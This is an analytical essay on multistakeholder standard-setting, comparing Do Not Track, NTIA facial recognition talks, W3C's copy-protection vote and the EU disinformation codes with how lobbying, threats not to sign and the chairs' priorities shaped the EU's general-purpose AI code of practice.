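Do Not Track is a browser setting that lets users signal to websites and advertisers that they prefer not to be tracked. When it is on, the browser adds "DNT: 1" to its requests for web pages. Companies can ignore the signal, so it is useful only if they agree to obey it and agree on what obeying it requires.

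Do Not Track goes back to a 2007 paper by ten consumer groups, according to the *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision on What Base Text to Use* (2013) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web. Industry took little interest at first. *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014), which is based on interviews with participants, reports that the major browser makers engaged seriously only after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, backed the idea in December 2010. W3C set up a working group in 2011. In February 2012, at an event with the White House and the FTC, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade groups, said it would start work on honouring browser signals and expected to finish within nine months.

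By March 2014 the working group had 99 participants from 42 organisations, plus seven invited experts. They included browser makers such as Apple and Mozilla, advertising trade groups, academics, and privacy organisations such as CDT and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

Under W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter*, the group sought consensus, but the chair could record a dissenter's objection and move on, so formally nobody had a veto. Tene and Hughes found, however, that the participants never settled how much agreement "consensus" required. At a workshop before the group was formed, people had hummed to show which definition of tracking they preferred. One participant complained to the researchers that billions of dollars were at stake and the room was trying to work out who had hummed louder.

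### What counts as tracking?

Privacy advocates wanted companies to collect less data. Advertisers were more willing to stop showing targeted adverts than to stop collecting the data used to target them.

In June 2013 the group's co-chair, Peter Swire, circulated a draft that defined tracking broadly, as keeping or using, after a page had loaded, any data that could be associated with a particular user or device. The draft then listed exceptions. The DAA proposed a much narrower definition that covered only a user's browsing history, meaning the addresses of the sites visited.

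Under the DAA's definition, keeping a score for how likely someone was to buy a product would not have counted as tracking, because a score is not a web address. If someone with Do Not Track turned on looked at several florists' websites, an advertising company could have noted the visits, deleted the addresses, kept a score for how likely that person was to buy flowers, and continued showing them adverts for flowers. Shane Wiley of Yahoo gave almost this example, in which the user behind "cookie ID 1234" scored 14 for buying flowers and 4 for off-road vehicles.

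In June 2012, EFF, Mozilla and Stanford had suggested a possible compromise: advertisers would target groups of at least 1,024 people, using a cookie that showed which group a user belonged to but not who the user was. Advertisers were open to targeting groups, but they wanted to sort people into them using a unique identifier for each user, which was what the advocates objected to.

The W3C memorandum records why the advertisers' position had hardened. The industry already had its own opt-out, which fewer than 2 million people had used by April 2013, in a country of more than 300 million. Honouring a similar signal from browsers must have seemed a small concession. But Microsoft decided to turn Do Not Track on by default in its browser. In July 2013 Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, said that its members were seeing the signal from 20–25% of users, that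 they expected it to approach 50% soon, and that treating it as an opt-out was "no longer tenable".

So the advertisers had offered a concession expecting few people to use it, then withdrew it when many did. They had a fair complaint about defaults. The signal was supposed to express a user's choice, and the group had agreed in June 2012 that browsers should not send it automatically. Antivirus programs and routers could also switch it on without asking the user. But the DAA responded by giving the signal a much weaker meaning for everybody, including people who had chosen it deliberately.

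### How the advocates won the text

In July 2013 Swire and his co-chair, Matthias Schunter, rejected the DAA's proposal and kept the June draft as the basis for further work. Both privacy groups and parts of the industry had objected to the advertisers' version. Apple's David Singer thought its definition of tracking was too loose, and the Online Publishers Association said consumers would not expect to keep getting targeted adverts after asking not to be tracked.

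People on both sides then left. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and one of the best-known privacy advocates in the group, resigned at the end of July. In a message preserved in W3C's *Re: Resignation from the Tracking Protection Working Group* (2013), Mayer counted 10 in-person meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails, and complained that the group still had no clear rules for making decisions. Another member replied that the chairs' ruling was the most fundamental step forward in two years.

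The DAA withdrew on 17 September. Its executive director, Mastria (2013), quoted Mayer's complaint about procedure in the withdrawal letter to support the advertisers' own. Mastria also argued that W3C was built to settle technical questions, not public policy. The Center for Digital Democracy replied in *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3* that the DAA's opposition was one of the main reasons the process had floundered. By June 2014 the DAA was asking W3C to abandon the project, according to Associations Now (2014).

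W3C carried on, and in January 2019 it published a text that gave privacy advocates much of what they had wanted. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across different contexts, and keeping, using or sharing "data derived from that activity" in other contexts. A score for buying flowers is derived from visits to florists, so the definition covers the practice that the DAA had tried to exclude.

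The rules for obeying the signal were strict too. In Doty, West and colleagues (2019), *Tracking Compliance and Scope*, a third party such as an advertising network may not link a user's activity across contexts without consent, except with permanently anonymised data or for four purposes:

- limiting how often someone sees the same advert;
- billing and auditing;
- security;
- fixing faults.

Advertisers kept some of what they wanted. A website that someone chose to visit could still collect data and tailor its adverts, and browsers were not to send the signal by default. A company could also ignore the signal if it said so and explained why.

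Hardly any of this took effect. All the major browsers could send the Do Not Track signal by 2018, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), but W3C closed the working group because too few companies adopted the rules for responding to it.

Swire had proposed early on that the standard should both change existing practice significantly and be widely adopted, but these aims conflicted. Once the advertisers had left, the remaining participants could write a standard closer to what advocates wanted, but advertisers were less likely to implement it. The charter gave advertisers no veto over the text, but they didn't need one because they could decline to implement it. A study of preference attainment that looked only at the final text would count Do Not Track as a considerable success for privacy groups.

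### Facial recognition without the privacy groups

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, began talks on commercial facial recognition in February 2014. According to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the goal was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct". Enforcement would have come from existing consumer law. Consumer Watchdog reported that the FTC could act against a company that publicly promised to follow a code and then broke it.

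Broadcasting & Cable's *NTIA Stakeholders Face Facial Recognition Decisions* reported that two important questions were still open when the participants met in June 2015: whether to allow or disallow facial recognition by default, and whether to exempt its use against fraud and theft.

Nine privacy advocates, from organisations including EFF, CDT and the American Civil Liberties Union, withdrew that month. In their joint statement, published by EFF (2015), they said companies should in many contexts need a person's consent before using facial recognition. They had also sought agreement on a much smaller point, that people should be able to walk down a public street without having companies they had never heard of track them and identify them by name. According to the statement, the industry participants could not agree on any concrete situation in which a company should have to get consent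 first.

Many companies were already more careful than this. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University, one of the nine, said that most leading companies turned on facial recognition only if customers chose it, because of state laws and "just good business sense". He complained, in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, that the trade associations had taken a weaker position than the companies they represented. This is plausible because an association has to keep its least willing members, so negotiating with associations may produce weaker standards than negotiating with their biggest members.

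The talks continued without the nine privacy groups. *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015) reported that the trade association NetChoice still expected consensus on transparency, notice, data security and some control over who else received the data. A year later, NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* covered those four subjects but did not ask companies to obtain consent. Industry prevailed on both open questions, because the text set no opt-in default and did not apply to uses such as catching shoplifters.

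Under most of the provisions, companies are only "encouraged" to act. A shop that wants to record its customers' faces, for instance, is encouraged to consider whether enrolment is voluntary or involuntary, but it may still enrol everyone without asking. The wording is firmer on data security, where companies "should" have reasonable safeguards. The planned enforceable code had become general guidelines that each company could apply as it thought best.

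The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) complained that consumers "have no say" under the recommendations and that the recommendations did not encourage companies to let people correct or delete their data. It said their one merit was that they helped make the case for legislation.

The nine objectors probably made the text easier to finish by leaving. Had they stayed, it would have been hard for anyone to announce a consensus, and NTIA recorded only that "a group of stakeholders" reached one. But staying might have produced no code rather than a better one, because the two sides had failed to agree on consent for 16 months. A group that thinks a weak code is worse than none gives up its power to block one by walking out, though it can then say publicly that it does not support the result.

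The privacy groups' exit had a very different effect from the advertisers' exit from Do Not Track. The Do Not Track standard could not work without the advertisers, but the companies that remained after the privacy groups left could finish without them, as the EU drafters did after Reporters Without Borders left.

### The copy-protection vote

W3C's next big dispute, over Encrypted Media Extensions, ended with a vote. This standard lets a browser play copy-protected video, such as streamed films, by connecting the web page to separate protection software. Film studios, streaming services and the main browser makers wanted it.

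Laws in the United States and some other countries allow legal action against people who bypass copy protection, even if they have a good reason, such as checking the software for security flaws. Critics led by EFF disliked building copy protection into the web, but their main request was only that W3C's members promise not to use such laws against researchers and others who did nothing else illegal. Companies could still have sued people who copied films.

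The members did not agree on this promise, and W3C's leadership decided to go ahead without it. EFF then forced a vote on the decision. Of the 185 members that took part, 108 (about 58%) supported the standard, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. W3C published the standard without the promise in September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day.

Lack of consensus kept the protection for researchers out but did not stop the standard. One reason is that the main browsers already supported the technology, so people would still have watched protected films in them if W3C had refused to publish. The promise not to sue, however, could exist only if the companies made it. W3C therefore had little to bargain with, as would any body in its position.

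Mason (2019), in *‘Lowering your standards’?*, describes technical web standards as one of the most important mechanisms of internet governance, with effects on privacy and freedom of speech. The copy-protection case supports that view, because a dispute that was formally about how a browser plays video affected who could safely look for flaws in software that millions of people use.

### The disinformation codes and the law behind them

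The EU's 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation is closer to the AI code, because the European Commission asked for it. Representatives of online platforms, other technology companies and the advertising industry agreed on the text. A separate Sounding Board, with members from the media, civil society, fact-checking and academia, could give an opinion but had no power over the result.

The Sounding Board harshly criticized the code for having no clear and meaningful commitments, no measurable objectives and no way to enforce compliance, but the companies still signed it.

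*The AIA Code of Practice* (Padova and Thess, 2024), a paper for the trade association CCIA, gives a more favourable account. It cites a 2020 study for the Commission which concluded that the code had produced "positive results". Both judgements can be true, because a vague code can lead companies to do some useful things while leaving outsiders unable to tell whether they have done enough.

The critics did much better in the second round. The strengthened code of June 2022 had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, along with indicators for reporting on them. Fact-checkers and civil society organisations were among its 34 original signatories. By then the EU had agreed on the Digital Services Act, under which the largest platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks and can face large fines if they don't. This gave companies a reason to accept detailed commitments, which could help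 them show they were meeting a legal duty.

Even so, the code stayed voluntary. Twitter left it in May 2023, though the Act still applied to the company. In February 2025 the Commission and the national regulators endorsed the text as a code of conduct under the Act, with effect from July. Before that, some large platforms cut back their commitments. Google, for example, opted out of those on fact-checking.

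This resembles what the advertisers did with Do Not Track. In both cases companies made a promise when it was easy to keep and reconsidered when it was about to become harder, either because many users had taken it up or because a regulator would start to rely on it. But a platform that drops a commitment still has to satisfy the Digital Services Act, while an advertiser that ignored Do Not Track broke no comparable American law.

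The threat of legislation has to be believable to have this effect. Pressure from the FTC brought browser makers to the Do Not Track talks, but no federal law followed when the talks stalled. Companies faced even less pressure over facial recognition. Grant (2015) said in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, that companies had "no incentive" to agree to anything that might constrain their business. The state laws that Bedoya mentioned seem to have changed companies' behaviour more than 28 months of federal talks did.

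### Who can afford to keep attending?

W3C's charter for the Do Not Track group estimated that taking part would take one working day a week. At that rate, a participant would have spent about 100 working days on it between the first meeting in September 2011 and the advertisers' departure. A large company can assign a lawyer and an engineer, but for a small charity, a fifth of one employee's time for two years, plus travel to meetings, is a serious commitment.

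Tene and Hughes also describe a "pay-to-play" barrier that may have favoured participants with more money. The chairs could reduce this problem by inviting individual experts, as they did with Mayer, but an invitation doesn't pay for an expert's time. Delay also favoured advertisers over advocates. Each time the group missed a deadline, advertisers could carry on collecting data under the arrangement that advocates had joined the group to change.

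Statistical evidence suggests that commercial conflict slows consensus. The economist Timothy Simcoe studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's basic technical standards, between 1993 and 2003. During those years the internet became a big business, and the IETF took longer to agree on new standards. Simcoe compared proposed standards with IETF documents that would not become standards, where participants had less to fight over. He linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from the result. The study did not measure which side won, but delay usually suits whoever benefits from the existing situation.

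Years of participation do not guarantee influence either. In a dissertation on human rights advocacy at the IETF, Cath-Speth (2021) found that IETF engineers mainly intervened in matters of public interest when their own political commitments were threatened. They valued liberty and autonomy, and tended to reject broader political questions about human rights.

That helps to explain one of civil society's clearest gains. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how extensively American and allied intelligence agencies were monitoring the internet. The following year the IETF declared pervasive monitoring a technical attack that protocol designers should try to make harder. At a newcomers' session during an IETF meeting in Dallas, Polan learned that the organisation now effectively treated privacy as its concern, though its norms discouraged working groups from discussing policy.

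Privacy advocates had long wanted this, but they did not have to outvote the engineers to get it. The engineers saw mass surveillance as an attack on something they had built and cared about, and they could write the countermeasures themselves. Advocates for Do Not Track were in a weaker position because the people who would have had to implement it made money from the practice it restricted.

### How far do these cases apply to AI codes?

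The IETF, W3C and NTIA all relied on participants to reach some kind of agreement. In contrast, the chairs wrote the EU's AI code, so no company or campaign group could hold up a draft by objecting. That is one reason the code was only about two months late, while the Do Not Track group was 18 months behind schedule when Mayer left. Having the chairs write the code also changed the burden on small organisations. They had to read long technical drafts and respond within weeks, but nobody could exhaust them by prolonging the talks for years.

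The EU's chairs were also more independent. The editors of the Do Not Track documents included employees of Google, Adobe, Apple and CDT, all of which had a position in the dispute. The EU's chairs were not allowed to have a financial stake, so they were freer to reject demands from either side.

The most important difference is that AI providers must comply with the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign its AI code, as Meta must after refusing to sign. An advertiser that rejected Do Not Track could carry on as before, and a company that disliked the NTIA's recommendations could ignore them. A walkout by an AI provider is therefore less damaging than the advertisers' walkout was, although the code would have lost much of its value if most of the large developers had also refused to sign.

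But a binding law does not make companies sign a code. Padova and Thess point out that by August 2024, six years after the EU's data protection law began to apply, regulators had approved only two transnational and six national codes of conduct under it. They give cost and the burdensome approval process as likely reasons. For the AI code, they advised making participation attractive to providers and having the AI Office clearly distinguish providers' input from everyone else's. The provider workshops that began two months later did roughly that, though the AI Office had its own reasons to hold them.

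AI developers may also have less to lose from some of the rules than advertisers did from limits on tracking, which threatened the way they made money. Testing a model for help with biological weapons takes time and may delay a release, but few companies expect to profit from providing such help. Do Not Track is therefore a poor guide to the argument over weapons risks, but a better one to copyright, where rightsholders want to restrict material that developers use to build their products. xAI's refusal to sign the copyright chapter fits this comparison.

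The number of companies matters too. Do Not Track needed action from a huge number of websites and advertising firms, most of which had never attended a meeting. The chairs of the EU code expected its safety chapter to cover between 5 and 15 providers. With so few companies, a regulator can follow what each one does, but a single refusal leaves a much bigger gap.

Finally, these four cases are well known partly because people fought over them. Standards that companies and advocates agree on quickly are rarely studied, so famous disputes make negotiation look more hopeless than it usually is. The cases help explain how a weaker side can lose, but they are less useful for estimating how often it does.

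## Why did some concerns survive and others not?

A participant has influenced a text if the text would have been different without them. Nobody can redraft the EU code without Google or a children's charity, so anyone explaining its contents has to infer influence from what is visible. Political scientists have worked on the same problem with laws and regulations for decades.

### How to infer influence

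*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) compares the main methods. Preference attainment compares what each group wanted with the final text. Process tracing follows one decision step by step: what a group wanted, whom it talked to, how the decision-makers responded, whether the text then changed, and whether the group was pleased.

Preference attainment can detect secret lobbying, because successful lobbying should show up in the final text. But it also counts every other cause that pushed the text in the same direction, so Dür expects it to overstate influence. Process tracing tends to understate influence because it misses meetings that left no record. It can also miss the influence a company had without lobbying, when officials guessed what it would object to and left those provisions out.

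Another method is to ask people who was influential. Dür reports that in EU trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained about the other side's power. The same thing happened with the EU code. Google said other participants heavily outweighed developers, while a source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that civil society felt "drowned out". Both complaints may be sincere, but they can't both be right about who had more influence.

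A more literal way to measure influence is to look for wording that comments and final rules share. Carpenter and colleagues (2022) collected over 260,000 comments on the rules that implemented the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. They found that agencies were more likely to use text from wealthier organisations' comments. According to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*, for each legal citation a comment contained, about 14 more of its words ended up in the final rule. The researchers concluded that wealthier organisations can pay for legal and technical skill, which in turn seems to help them get changes made.

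Matching wording works less well for the EU code because many of the companies' apparent gains were deletions, which leave no words to match. Shared wording can also hide the source of a change. Google and Microsoft used identical language to ask for the code's coverage of discrimination to become optional, so even if the chairs had copied it, nobody could tell which company's paper they had used.

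### A high score without any influence

Suppose a trade association asks for ten changes to a draft code and gets eight, while a small charity asks for ten and gets two. The association's preference attainment is 80% and the charity's is 20%.

Now suppose the drafters' lawyers had warned them, a week before any comments arrived, that eight measures went beyond the law. The association wanted the same eight removed, but the drafters would have cut them anyway. The charity had noticed two gaps that everyone else missed, and the drafters filled them because of its letter. The association therefore caused none of the changes and the charity caused two, even though the association has the higher score. Researchers could establish this by process tracing, but only if someone had kept the lawyers' warning and let them see it.

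A real lobby paper presents a similar problem. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* criticises the second draft and names no author, but the Bundestag lobby register's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025) lists it under an entry belonging to Google's German subsidiary. Five of its requests are easy to compare with the third draft:

- **Performance indicators that don't prescribe methods.** The chairs dropped the indicators altogether.
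- **Public disclosure only where necessary.** The third draft added that condition.
- **A list of risks that providers can reduce at the level of the model.** Discrimination left the mandatory list, though the paper does not mention it by name.
- **No mandatory third-party risk assessment.** The third draft made outside assessment the default again.
- **"Reasonable efforts" as the standard for copyright checks on datasets.** The third draft used those words.

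A fairer score is three out of five, not four, because one of the paper's requests had largely been met already. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* shows that the second draft asked only for reasonable efforts in checking other people's datasets. Each of the three remaining changes has other possible causes.

How successful a group appears also depends on the starting point used to measure it. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) scores a group by how much closer the outcome is to its ideal than the result would have been without an agreement. In a dispute over tyre noise, 0 meant no tighter limits, which would have been the result without a new law, and 100 meant the strictest limit anyone wanted. The actual result was 75. Environmental groups wanted 100, so the law reduced their distance from their ideal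 from 100 to 25, a gain of 75. Manufacturers wanted 0, so they lost 75.

For the EU code, this means that the same provision can be a win or a loss for companies, depending on the comparison. The code's provisions on outside assessment are better for companies than those in the first draft, but worse for them than the AI Act alone, which doesn't specify who must test a model. Most complaints about a "watered-down" code compare it with the first draft, while most complaints about "overreach" compare it with the Act.

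### Does business usually win?

In the United States, agencies generally have to invite public comments on proposed rules. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had important influence over the final rules and other commenters did not. The influence of business grew as its share of the comments rose.

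*Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, later work by Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, complicates this. The researchers used a language model to code more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules proposed by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Firms' stated positions agreed with the SEC's proposals 64% of the time, against 39% for small investors. But when the researchers compared answers to the same question, firms were only 1.2 percentage points more likely than the average letter writer to agree with the provisions that the SEC adopted. Small investors did best on provisions that it dropped. Firms that met officials were about 7 percentage points more likely to agree with a proposal, though the researchers say these results don't prove that the letters or meetings had any effect.

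*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that computational studies of large numbers of comments find weak links at best between commenters' requests and final rules. It also cites a study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An official who quotes a comment may therefore be showing only that someone read it. The EU code's chairs often mentioned what "providers" or "stakeholders" had told them, and those mentions may not mean that the feedback changed the code either.

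Dür and colleagues examined 70 EU legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010 and found that 65% of citizen groups gained from the outcome, compared with 39% of business actors. Many businesses opposed new EU rules altogether, so almost any law was a loss for them. Business did better when there was little conflict, and it was more successful than citizen groups where the European Parliament had only a limited role. The drafting of the EU code was full of conflict, which should have helped civil society, but companies should have benefited from Parliament having no vote on the text.

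*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) may offer the closest parallel to the code's final months. It examines more than 1,500 American regulations during review by the White House budget office, a late stage when groups can still lobby. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Critics allege that a few companies had private meetings about the EU code after March 2025. If they did, this was the kind of setting in which business lobbying has worked elsewhere.

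### Five explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Privileged access | Changes follow meetings with providers and match what providers asked for there |
| The threat not to sign | Large providers win on the points they care about most, especially once a refusal looks likely |
| A firm basis in the AI Act | Measures that the Act clearly supports survive, whoever opposes them |
| The chairs' expertise and priorities | Risks that the chairs already took seriously survive, even against industry |
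| Outside political pressure | The text becomes lighter after governments or senior politicians intervene |

These explanations are compatible. A company can use a private meeting to threaten not to sign, and a drafter who wants to concede can usually find a legal reason to do so. The explanations are easiest to tell apart where they predict different results, or where a change came too early for one of them to have caused it.

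If access alone explained which concerns survived, providers should have done better in the first draft. They had their first workshop with the chairs three weeks before that draft, yet it had no specific exemption from outside assessment and six risks on its mandatory list.

### The threat not to sign

Meta made the most open threat. On 4 February 2025, between the second and third drafts, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the code "unworkable and infeasible" at a company event in Brussels (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*). He also complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models". Euronews (2025) reports that Kaplan said in February that Meta would not sign, but in Corporate Europe Observatory's account, the company would not sign unless the text changed significantly. The difference matters because only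 a conditional refusal gives drafters a reason to make concessions.

Google's position was more ambiguous. Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reports that Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, called the code a "step in the wrong direction", and Corporate Europe Observatory says the company cast doubt on its participation. Google probably had more bargaining power than Meta because it could still offer to sign.

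The drafters had good reason to want the companies' signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some people in the EU had made these signatures the "currency" of the code's success, which let companies dilute the code by threatening not to sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies, so the drafters would not give them everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

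The third draft, which appeared five weeks after Kaplan's speech, left out the performance indicators and removed discrimination from the mandatory list. Twelve European digital associations called it "encouraging - but still insufficient", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. They may have said this to keep up pressure that was working, or because they honestly thought the text was only halfway to being acceptable.

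Agence Europe reported that Google and Meta had still not decided whether to sign when the final text came out in July. Google then signed and Meta refused. In Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), Kaplan complained of legal uncertainties and of measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The cuts therefore did not persuade Meta to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati had already pointed out that Meta announced its refusal months before the final text existed, which suggests that its decision had little to do with the details. Google's signature fits the threat explanation better, though it might have signed a stricter code too.

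Nemitz and Oueslati also thought the Commission was underestimating its own position, because at the time it could still have adopted the code without the companies' signatures. They were right about the law, but a threat that is weaker than it looks can still work if the people receiving it take it seriously.

### Pressure from Washington and Brussels

Political pressure grew in the same weeks. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance warned that EU regulation could "kill" the technology, and Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". It also reports that the Trump administration threatened tariffs that month on governments that taxed or fined big technology companies.

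Virkkunen's promise is the best evidence for the political explanation because the AI Office is part of the Commission and the third draft was due the following week. But Corporate Europe Observatory presents the promise as following criticism from Meta and Google, so it may equally be evidence that the companies' threats worked. The promise could also have meant only that the code would add nothing to the Act. Virkkunen did not write the text, so her promise explains a particular cut only if the chairs heard it, directly or through the AI Office, and acted on it.

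The American government's letter is better known but explains less. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported on 25 April that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments, arguing that the EU should not adopt the code in its current form. In *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, people familiar with the letter said it called the code excessively burdensome. One of them said it asked the EU to pause the phased introduction of the whole AI Act until the American objections were addressed.

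The mission sent the letter after the third draft, so it cannot have influenced that draft. It might have affected the final text, in which the chairs reduced the whistleblower promise to an example and limited outside assessment to model evaluations. But they also strengthened the duty to look for further risks. The letter's most ambitious reported request failed, since the duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as planned. Agence Europe reported the Commission's public position under the headline *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*.

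European politicians pushed in the other direction. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act feared the EU was considering weaker rules because of lobbying by US companies and pressure from the Trump administration. They protested the removal of discrimination from the mandatory list, but it was not restored. Political pressure therefore cannot explain much without a reason why pressure from Washington would count for more than pressure from the Parliament.

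### Loss of control and automated AI research

Hugging Face asked the chairs to make three of the four remaining risks optional, including loss of control. All three stayed on the list, even though Hugging Face was one of the companies invited to the provider workshops, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. An invitation therefore did not guarantee that a company would get what it asked for, at least if the company was less important to the code than Google.

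Loss of control stayed in the code, but this is a weaker test of whether developers could change the text by threatening not to sign, because there is no public evidence that any of the largest developers made its signature depend on removing this risk.

The chairs' own views are a better explanation. Yoshua Bengio had warned publicly about losing control of AI before the AI Office appointed him, so he could be expected to want to keep this risk in the code. The law also supports keeping it. Recital 110 mentions unintended problems of control, and loss of control fits even the narrow definition of systemic risk, because a weak model is unlikely to escape anyone's control.

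It is harder to explain why automated AI research stopped being a separate risk. The change came in the second draft, on 19 December 2024, before Meta's announcement, Vance's speech and Trump's return to office, so public threats from Meta and pressure from the new administration can't have caused it. Providers may have asked for it in private, but there is no public record of this.

Recital 110 also mentions models that train other models, so this concern had legal support but was still dropped. The most plausible explanation is the chairs' own at the time, that a capability is not in itself a risk. They were using expert judgement, but they did not simply keep everything that safety researchers worry about.

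Explaining the code by the chairs' priorities is risky because the explanation can fit any outcome. If a risk stays in the code, one can say the chairs cared about it, and if it is dropped, one can say they thought about it carefully. The explanation is informative only where there is independent evidence of what the chairs thought, such as Bengio's earlier warnings or the reasons published with a draft.

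### Discrimination and outside assessment

All five explanations can account for the demotion of discrimination, so it doesn't help us choose between them, even though it looks like strong evidence of corporate influence. Two large providers had asked for it, some companies were threatening not to sign, and the Commission wanted a lighter code. The definition of systemic risk can also be read narrowly, and none of the vice-chairs came from a consumer or children's rights group.

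Comparing it with outside assessment is more useful, because the arguments about the Act's history pointed the other way. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) wrote as negotiators of the AI Act that making these risks voluntary "was never the intention" of the final deal. They included Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act; Carme Artigas, who represented the member states; and two centre-right politicians. Like CDT, they relied on Article 3(65) and Recital 110, and they argued that a code could not narrow what lawmakers had agreed.

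Companies made a similar argument about outside assessment, but for the opposite purpose. Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* said lawmakers had explicitly rejected mandatory third-party assessment during the negotiations and the first draft had brought it back. The negotiators' intentions don't explain what stayed in the code. Discrimination came off the mandatory list despite them, and outside assessment remained the default, with exemptions, instead of becoming voluntary.

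The articles can account for both results, since the narrow reading of "systemic risk" excludes discrimination in general, while the Act leaves room for a conditional duty to use outside testers. But the chairs were not equally strict about every risk. Ordinary software and weak models can help manipulate people too, yet manipulation stayed on the list after the chairs narrowed its definition. They could have kept a narrower version of discrimination in the same way, so the law allowed them to demote it but did not require them to.

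Outside assessment is also the best evidence that company power doesn't explain every outcome. Microsoft and several trade associations had opposed making it mandatory, yet the third draft restored it as the default just when Meta and Google were most publicly hostile to the code. The chairs would have been unlikely to do this if they had been willing to concede anything to get companies to sign.

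The companies may have minded external evaluation less than they said. A source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had resisted it, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Dür, writing about how to measure influence, points out that a group that wins on only 20% of the issues can still be very influential if those are the issues it cares about. The threat not to sign should therefore have had its greatest effect on copyright.

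### Why organised rightsholders lost ground

Rightsholders had advantages that most campaign groups lacked. They made up a quarter of the respondents to the early consultation, they had professional associations, and Article 53 expressly requires a copyright policy. They still lost much of what they had gained in the early drafts.

Slaughter and May counted eleven copyright measures in the second draft and six in the third. Publishing a summary of the copyright policy was no longer required, only encouraged. Rightsholders could now complain about breaches of the code's copyright section, but not about the use of their works in training, as the second draft had allowed. The third draft also reduced checks on third-party datasets to finding out whether the crawlers that collected the material had respected robots.txt. The final text dropped that check too, according to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts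 on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice*.

This pattern supports the threat explanation. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, had called copyright the "make or break" chapter in a paper quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory. xAI refused to sign even the weakened chapter.

The legal explanation is weaker, but it still explains part of the result. The Act has no provision on publishing the copyright policy, so the chairs had a reason to make publication optional. Firm legal support for a subject may keep a chapter on it in the code without preserving the chapter's details.

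Some evidence also suggests that companies weren't to blame for every cut. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, reports that the responsible chair spoke of dropping the dataset checks because of criticism "from all categories of stakeholders". But rightsholders could have criticised the checks as too weak while providers criticised them as too strict, in which case only the providers would have been happy to see them dropped.

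Providers and civil society both opposed early measures to stop downstream products from generating material similar to protected works. COMMUNIA feared that these would require filters that blocked lawful uses. The chairs removed the measures in the second draft. A study of preference attainment would count this as a success for both groups, but it would not show whether either had caused the removal.

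Rightsholders also won a concession late in the process. The chairs had long insisted that the code could require full compliance only with robots.txt, because it was the only international standard for refusing AI crawlers. Rightsholders and COMMUNIA had both asked for a broader commitment. The final text adds other machine-readable signals if standards bodies adopt them, or if they are technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and agreed through an inclusive process at EU level. The chairs made this change after the American letter and during the months when companies allegedly had privileged access, so industry was not the only group to win concessions in that period.

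### Were the cuts simply sensible?

The most charitable explanation is that the chairs removed measures from the early drafts after people pointed out that they were unworkable or went beyond the Act. This is plausible because the chairs wrote the first draft in a few weeks and called it unfinished. Kutterer and Karathanasis report that the third draft was late because the chairs wanted it to reflect participants' feedback and be legally robust. A legal check during the delay would explain why the chairs read "systemic risk" more strictly in March than in December.

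Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, welcomed the final code as simpler and closer to the wording of the law, but still wanted the Commission to revise broad, vaguely worded testing duties. Bitkom represents companies that benefit from a lighter code, so its approval could equally reflect successful lobbying.

Drafters find it hard to judge whether a measure is unworkable, because the companies that would have to carry it out have most of the relevant information and a reason to exaggerate. Nemitz and Oueslati note that Google once said it could not handle requests under the EU's right to erasure and now deals with them in large numbers. Carmakers have often fought stricter emission limits and met them soon afterwards. Drafters should therefore ask for evidence that a measure is impractical, without assuming that every such complaint is false. The chairs seem to have managed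 this quite well with the exemption for providers that cannot find an outside evaluator.

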